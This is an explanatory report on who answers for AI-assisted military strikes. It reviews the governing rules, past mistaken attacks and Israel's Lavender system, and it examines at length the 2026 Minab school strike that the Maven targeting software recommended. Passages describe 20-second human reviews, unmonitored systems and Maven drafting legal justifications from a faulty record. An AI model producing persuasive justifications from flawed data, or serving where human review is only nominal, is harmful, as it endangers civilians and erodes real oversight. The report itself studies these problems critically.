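| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends a target? |
|---|---|---|
| Law of war | Binding on states and their forces | Yes, because it governs every attack, however the attacker found the target |
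| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding inside the Pentagon | Mostly no, unless the software is part of a weapon system |
| Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | Guidance in a memo | Yes |
| 2023 Political Declaration | Not binding | Yes |
| Planned UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Undecided | Probably not, if a person selects the target and orders the attack |

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but, as Lyngaas points out, leaves open what counts as appropriate. Anyone who authorises the use of the weapons it covers must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. Breaking Defense reported that a Pentagon official told reporters the directive doesn't ban any particular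 weapon.

The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2023) gives remotely operated armed drones as an example. The directive would therefore apply to a drone that attacked the missile building, but probably not to the separate software that put the building on the list. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that software that fuses data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring Maven much closer to being subject to the directive's testing and review requirements.

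The government has had a chance to make such a change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. No updated version had become public by early December. The memorandum does hold commanders accountable, but in a passage about civil liberties and privacy that doesn't mention targeting. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Hegseth how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by the recommendations of decision-support systems.

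Targeting doctrine applies to Maven more directly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story, reports that the Pentagon revised its joint doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter describes an expected shift from humans initiating actions to AI initiating them while humans monitor. This would move the commander from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines for AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't provide any. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

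The responsible-AI tenets in the Pentagon's 2021 memo cover decision tools as well as weapons. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a Government Accountability Office audit in which auditors surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. If nobody monitors a system, a commander can't know its current error rate, and a lawyer will struggle to show that the commander should have known it.

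The United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers military AI generally, including decision-support systems. The endorsing states say they will use AI within a responsible human chain of command and train personnel to understand the technology's limits and reduce automation bias. These commitments fit the authorising commander's situation better than most of the rules on autonomous weapons do, but no court can enforce them.

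The UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons concern autonomous weapons. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person operating such a weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, whereas a commander who approves a strike on a named building does. Al Bayan's *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to open fire?") reports the ICRC's view that the decision to attack stays with an operator who picks the target and orders the attack, even if AI helps with a task such as navigation.

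One clause in the draft text would have required a human to verify an AI-selected military target before the strike. The American and Russian delegations had it removed, along with requirements that the weapons operate predictably and reliably, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report.

The November conference then had to decide what to do with the draft. About 100 states favoured negotiating binding rules, Al Bayan reports, while the United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing law was enough. Because the convention works by consensus, the objectors could block any mandate they disliked. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so on 21 November the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer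 robots' pact*.

Government experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the text and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Even a binding treaty of the scope under discussion would probably not change the general duties of verification, precaution and proportionality for a commander who approves Maven's list.

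## How officials have responded to actual strikes

Most penalties that military law allows depend on a superior deciding to investigate and then acting on the result. Armies faced that decision long before software recommended targets. Four mistaken attacks in which AI recommendations were not the issue give some idea of what has happened to the people responsible.

### Four mistaken attacks

In July 1988, during a gun battle with Iranian boats, the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, killing 290 people. The navy's investigators concluded that the ship's combat system had worked as designed and that the crew had misread its data under stress. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci accepted advice to discipline nobody. The captain, Will Rogers, later received the Legion of Merit for his period in command, with a citation that didn't mention the airliner.

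In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The crew was looking for a building several hundred metres away that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing and could not consult the no-strike list, which included the hospital. Investigators blamed human error and failures of procedure and equipment. The military gave 16 people administrative punishments, such as reprimands or removal from command, but no one faced a court-martial. According to Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, President Obama apologised, and the United States paid $6,000 to the family of each person killed and $3,000 to each of the injured, some of whom found the sum insulting.

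A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called it a righteous strike, and the Pentagon admitted the mistake only after journalists had reconstructed the driver's day. The Air Force's inspector general found poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read ambiguous evidence as support for what one already believes), but no breach of the law of war. Two senior commanders recommended that nobody be punished, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin agreed.

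Israel acted much faster in April 2024, after its drones hit three World Central Kitchen cars one after another and killed seven aid workers. The charity had cleared its route with the army, but the details had not reached the officers directing the drones. Investigators found that officers had mistakenly believed gunmen were in the cars and had broken standing procedures. The army dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three of their superiors, including the head of Southern Command.

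Officials punished people after Kunduz and the convoy attack, where investigators could point to procedures that somebody had ignored. They punished no one after Vincennes and Kabul, where they said people had misunderstood what they saw. This fits the legal point that a broken procedure is easier to prove than an unreasonable judgement. But Doctors Without Borders and World Central Kitchen are international organisations and could also keep a case in the news, while the family in Kabul depended on reporters taking an interest. Four cases are too few to show whether the broken procedures or the publicity mattered more.

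In both cases where officials disciplined individuals, they also changed how their forces worked.

### The dispute over Lavender

The accusation against Israel's use of Lavender concerns a practice covering thousands of strikes, which makes it harder to investigate than one attack on a convoy. Abraham's sources described reviews of about 20 seconds. They said that before any of those reviews, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's choices by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and got permission to use its lists widely. They also said the army allowed strikes on junior militants that were expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians.

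If this is right, the officers who spent 20 seconds on a name were following a policy, and much of the blame belongs to whoever decided from the sample that 90% was good enough. Nobody has publicly identified that person.

The Israeli military replied in April 2024 that it doesn't use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definitions. It added that commanders assess the expected civilian harm separately for every strike.

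The two accounts contradict each other less than they appear to, because the military mostly described its rules, while the sources described what they had done. An army can require officers to examine each target independently, and those officers may still spend only 20 seconds on it. The disagreement over whether Lavender "identifies" militants may also be partly about wording, because a database that ranks people by their likely ties to an armed group identifies suspects, even if a person has to approve each one.

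Kahn and colleagues doubt that officers decided within seconds. They and the sources could both be right if the 20 seconds covered only the last look at a name, after other staff had worked on the file. The sources, however, said that officers didn't have to examine the raw intelligence. An outsider can't settle this without the army's logs. Critics often repeat the short reviews as established fact. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), for instance, says that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on verifying and approving a target, without mentioning that anyone disputes it.

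The convoy case shows that the Israeli army can investigate a strike in four days and remove officers when it wants to. The army is not known to have disciplined any officer for approving a target that Lavender had wrongly recommended. Either it found no such fault, it dealt with the matter privately, or nobody investigated.

### A strike in Iraq with no record of the software

The United States has had trouble establishing even whether AI was involved in a strike. An American strike in Iraq in 2024 killed a civilian, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. A Central Command official had told Bloomberg that Maven's recognition software helped find targets for a wave of strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. But Hehir reports that when the Pentagon was later pressed about civilian deaths in reportedly AI-assisted strikes in Iraq that year, it said it couldn't determine whether AI had been used.

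That answer doesn't excuse the commander, who is responsible for the strike however the target was chosen. But an investigator who doesn't know where the intelligence came from can't apply Corn's test of whether relying on it was reasonable. Filler's hope that software will make commanders more accountable also depends on someone keeping the record.

Officials may not have been able to answer the question from any single log. If an analyst notices a building because software drew a box round it, then studies it for a week and writes a report, the final target file may contain no record of the software. Armies would have to record where each lead came from from the start, which is tedious but requires no new technology.

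### The school in Minab

The best-documented case is the attack on Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on the first day of the 2026 war. The school was in session when it was hit, at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a teacher at the preschool next door described glass shattering over the floor and a second explosion soon after. The teacher then led five- and six-year-olds into the street, telling them not to look back.

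Accounts of the death toll differ. Drop Site News reporters counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Air Force Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 dead, while CNN, citing Iranian state media, gave 168 as the number of children killed. Iranian officials have since said that more than 175 people died. In all of these counts, most of the dead were children.

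There is much less doubt that the United States fired. Video from the same day shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and Just Security notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. By 11 March, an internal US military inquiry had preliminarily reached the same conclusion.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building was once part of the neighbouring base, which belongs to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in the Oman Observer, describes how the site changed. A fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers were removed, three public entrances opened, and the school had a website. A sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted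 blue and pink.

The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps files on possible targets, still labelled the building as military when it passed the data to Central Command. Officers there turned the data into coordinates for the missiles. They were responsible for checking the data, and intelligence staff were supposed to update old records with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Officials told the newspaper that this sometimes doesn't happen in the first days of a war.

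American analysts had recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which relays Bloomberg's September investigation. NDTV also cites a New York Times report that targeting staff had used seven-year-old satellite imagery in which the school didn't appear. This is puzzling, since commercial images showed the dividing walls by 2017 and a football pitch by 2018. Perhaps the imagery was older than reported, or perhaps it did show signs of a school and nobody recognised them. An analyst could fairly be criticised for missing a playground, but not for failing to find a school in a picture taken before it existed.

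CNN's sources went further and blamed senior commanders, who they said had ignored warnings about out-of-date intelligence on potential targets for the sake of "expediency". They said this led directly to the strike (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* repeats their account). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts couldn't update all the records before the attack began. If the sources are right, some commanders knew that part of the list was unreliable and used it anyway. That would be a more serious fault than trusting a record that looked sound, but the sources didn't say which commanders had received the warnings or whether any warning mentioned Minab.

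The administration also contributed to the haste by wanting an overwhelming attack at short notice, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit planned targets is different from responding to an attack, especially when a country starts the operation by choice. The school was a fixed building on a list compiled over years, and nothing in the public record suggests that it would have been harder to hit a week later.

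A review by the Pentagon's specialists in civilian harm, who studied how people used the area around a target, could also have caught the mistake. Under Hegseth, Central Command's team of these specialists fell from ten to one, although ProPublica reports that "a handful" of the posts were refilled for the Iran campaign. None of the specialists reviewed the Minab site, and nobody was required to ask them, so the commander who approved the strike may have followed the procedure exactly.

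### What AI did and did not do at Minab

In March, officials told reporters that AI was an unlikely cause of a deadly strike on a school in Iran. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) drew on former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who blamed the analysts who build target lists. They said the compound had probably been on such a list for years, and that reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike. A reviewer who noticed something odd could have asked for software to compare old and new satellite pictures, but it is unclear whether anyone did. On this account, AI might have saved the school, since an internet search was enough to find it.

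By September the account had changed, with Bloomberg reporting that the Pentagon's own investigators saw over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. The school had been entered into Maven under its old military label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some Central Command staff had expected the system to flag outdated or inconsistent information, but it didn't. It remains unclear why they expected this.

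The March and September accounts are compatible because they concern different mistakes. People created the wrong record and failed to correct it. Later, other people trusted software to catch such errors, and it didn't flag this one. Kahn and colleagues would call the second mistake an error of omission. Much of the public argument has been about whether AI chose the school, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* is right that the reporting doesn't show the software independently deciding to attack it. But even if the software chose nothing, an officer can rely on it too much by assuming that a target on its screen has already been checked.

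Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, first published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. These numbers are alarming but have little bearing on Minab, because the coordinates came from a database and no software had to recognise the school in a picture. The same article reports that Maven, using Claude, also drafted legal justifications for strikes, which is more relevant here. If a justification takes its facts from a wrong record, it will repeat the mistake in more persuasive language. A commander who read both the target file and the legal note might then think that two sources agreed when there was only one. It isn't known whether anyone drafted or read such a note for the school.

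Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contract covers. This is similar to the gap that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described between a system's makers and its users.

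After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The addition suggests that an automatic check was technically possible before February, and that either nobody had ordered one or nobody had finished it. It doesn't prove the earlier version was defective, since companies often improve products after an accident. Palantir faces little risk from a lawsuit, because military contractors are protected from product liability, as Crootof notes.

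### What officials said about responsibility

President Trump first blamed Iran, saying on 7 March, with Hegseth beside him, that the strike "was done by Iran" and that Iranian munitions were inaccurate. Two days later, when a reporter asked why he was the only official saying so, he replied that he didn't know enough about it and would accept the inquiry's findings. In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty" (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*), but on 24 June he also said "I don't think it was us". In July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

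Hegseth avoided the question of fault. He told *60 Minutes* in March that the Pentagon was still investigating and that the United States never targets civilians. His office sent questions about AI's role to Central Command, which declined to answer. He was more definite when he spoke about AI in general to the Senate Armed Services Committee that spring. Lyngaas reports that he said, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool "rests with the human operator and the chain of command".

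These statements are probably accurate. They also imply that a human decided to strike the school, or at least approved a list that included it. The Pentagon has never said who that was. "The human operator and the chain of command" could mean a targeting officer, Admiral Cooper, Hegseth, the president or any of the many people in between. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence chief at Central Command, was a little more specific at a panel discussion in March. She said that a commander somewhere would ultimately be held responsible, not a machine or a software engineer.

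Officials have more readily connected results with the software when describing success. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called Maven "revolutionary" in a video that Palantir posted in March. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded Central Command before Cooper, credited a system built there with allowing US forces to attack over a thousand targets every 24 hours. Nobody at the Pentagon has publicly described the school as one of those targets, though the comparison is loose because Stanley and Kurilla were praising a programme rather than discussing one failed strike.

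Critics outside the government have spread the blame widely. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch rejected the idea of a "blameless mistake", arguing that the military had clearly failed to take all feasible precautions (Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026)). UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and wrote that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Matt Howard of About Face, an anti-war veterans' organisation, told Truthout that everyone who decided to target the school should answer for it, beginning with Hegseth, and that Palantir was equally responsible. The UN investigators and Human Rights Watch were judging the American military as a whole, and would need the internal file to judge the officer who approved the strike.

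### Congress and the unpublished investigation

On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth to ask whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. Forty-six Democratic senators had sent a similar request days before. The Pentagon replied that Central Command had appointed an investigating officer from outside its chain of command and would share the results with Congress once the investigation was complete.

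Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike and, according to CNN's sources, sent their findings to Central Command in April. Cooper testified in May that the case was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base. By 19 May he was saying the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026)). The satellite pictures cast some doubt on his description of the site, because they show a wall between the school and the base.

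Sending an outside officer to investigate makes the interviews more independent. But the findings went back to Central Command, whose officers had prepared the coordinates and whose head had ordered the investigation. CNN also reported that, as of early July, the military had not ordered the separate intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. In such a review, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, examine all the available evidence. One source said the review couldn't take place alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted Trump, and its director lost his job.

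The delay also caused practical problems. Central Command restricted the interview material to a few officers, CNN's sources said, although commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could have used it. Commanders can't guard against a fault in the target database if the people who know about it aren't allowed to explain it.

Stassis (2026), in *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, reports that in June senators added a provision to the annual defence bill that would restrict Hegseth's travel money until the Pentagon released information about the school strike and about strikes on boats. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account within a week and a plan to prevent a similar mistake. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, quote a Pentagon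 official's reply that the investigation was ongoing and there were no updates.

In September the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives that holds hearings but can't pass legislation, took up AI targeting more generally. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). Hegseth's statement to senators is open to this objection because he said that humans make the decisions, but not how long they had or what they looked at.

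More than 70 Democrats wrote to Hegseth again on 8 October, asking when Congress and the public would see the Minab findings and which targeting practices had changed since February. The letter, published by the Office of Rep. Jason Crow (2026), set a deadline of 26 October. A week after the letter went out, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the Minab report until after the November elections at the earliest, though officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for months (republished in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon still publicly described the investigation as ongoing.

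The Pentagon did not release its findings before the elections. The Atlantic, as summarised by 72news.ru, reported in late November that officials had still not explained the causes of the strike, and that the Pentagon had refused requests from senators of both parties to visit its bases in the region. By early December the Pentagon had still not published its findings or announced a penalty for anyone, and no plan to compensate the families had become public.

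That could change in 2027. The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it. A military can avoid such a deadline indefinitely by calling its investigation ongoing, so the bill's wording may matter less than who controls the committees. Democrats won both chambers and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, though the bill was still unsettled in mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

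### Whether anyone has answered for an AI-assisted strike

The table compares Minab with the four older cases. The times run from the attack to the announcement of a decision on discipline.

| Attack | Time to a decision | Decision | Main cause officials gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | About 7 weeks | No punishment | Crew misread data under stress |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Almost 7 months | 16 administrative punishments | Human error, with failures of procedure and equipment |
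| Kabul, 2021 | About 3½ months | No punishment | Confirmation bias and poor communication |
| World Central Kitchen, 2024 | 4 days | 2 officers dismissed, 3 reprimanded | Misidentification and broken procedures |
| Minab, 2026 | None after 9 months | None announced | None given publicly |

In all four older cases, officials admitted that their own forces had carried out the attack and gave a reason for it, even when they punished nobody. After Minab, they have publicly done neither. The explanations come from anonymous sources, who mostly blame the data and the rush, then the reliance on Maven, and, in CNN's account, senior commanders who ignored warnings. On the record, the president blamed Iran and later doubted that anyone could know, while the Pentagon has insisted on human responsibility but has not named anyone responsible.

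There is no public case in the United States or Israel of an officer being punished for approving a strike that an AI system recommended. Governments have used the principle of human control mainly to answer the charge that machines are deciding whom to kill. The principle could also justify identifying the person who approved a strike and asking what they checked, but there is no sign that anyone has used it that way yet.

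The silence over Minab may have more to do with this administration and an unpopular war than with Maven, so it is weak evidence that AI lets commanders escape blame. The Pentagon has treated other recent strikes on Iran in much the same way. It denied responsibility for a missile that killed 21 people at a sports hall in Lamerd, and had not publicly acknowledged a bomb that killed five at or near a wedding in Kuhestak on 1 September, according to the Office of Rep. Jason Crow. The Kuhestak bomb reportedly missed a communications site, which is an ordinary weapon failure. The Kabul strike also ended without punishment, under a different president and without an AI recommendation.

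So far, the record doesn't fit the moral crumple zone well either. Elish would expect a person close to the failure to be blamed, such as the officer who entered the coordinates or the analyst whose 2019 note led to no action, but no such person has been named. The unpublished report could change this. If it leads to punishment for a few junior analysts and leaves out the deadline, the staff cuts and the ignored warnings, the outcome will look much like what Elish describes.

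These few cases are not typical. They became known because the victims were schoolchildren or aid workers, or because journalists kept asking about them. An army may have privately reprimanded officers over other AI-assisted strikes, or investigated strikes and correctly found that the commander had done everything a careful officer could. Successful strikes and rightly rejected Maven recommendations are even harder to study, because they are unlikely to prompt an inquiry. And if the Pentagon can't determine whether AI was used in a strike in Iraq, some relevant cases can't be identified.
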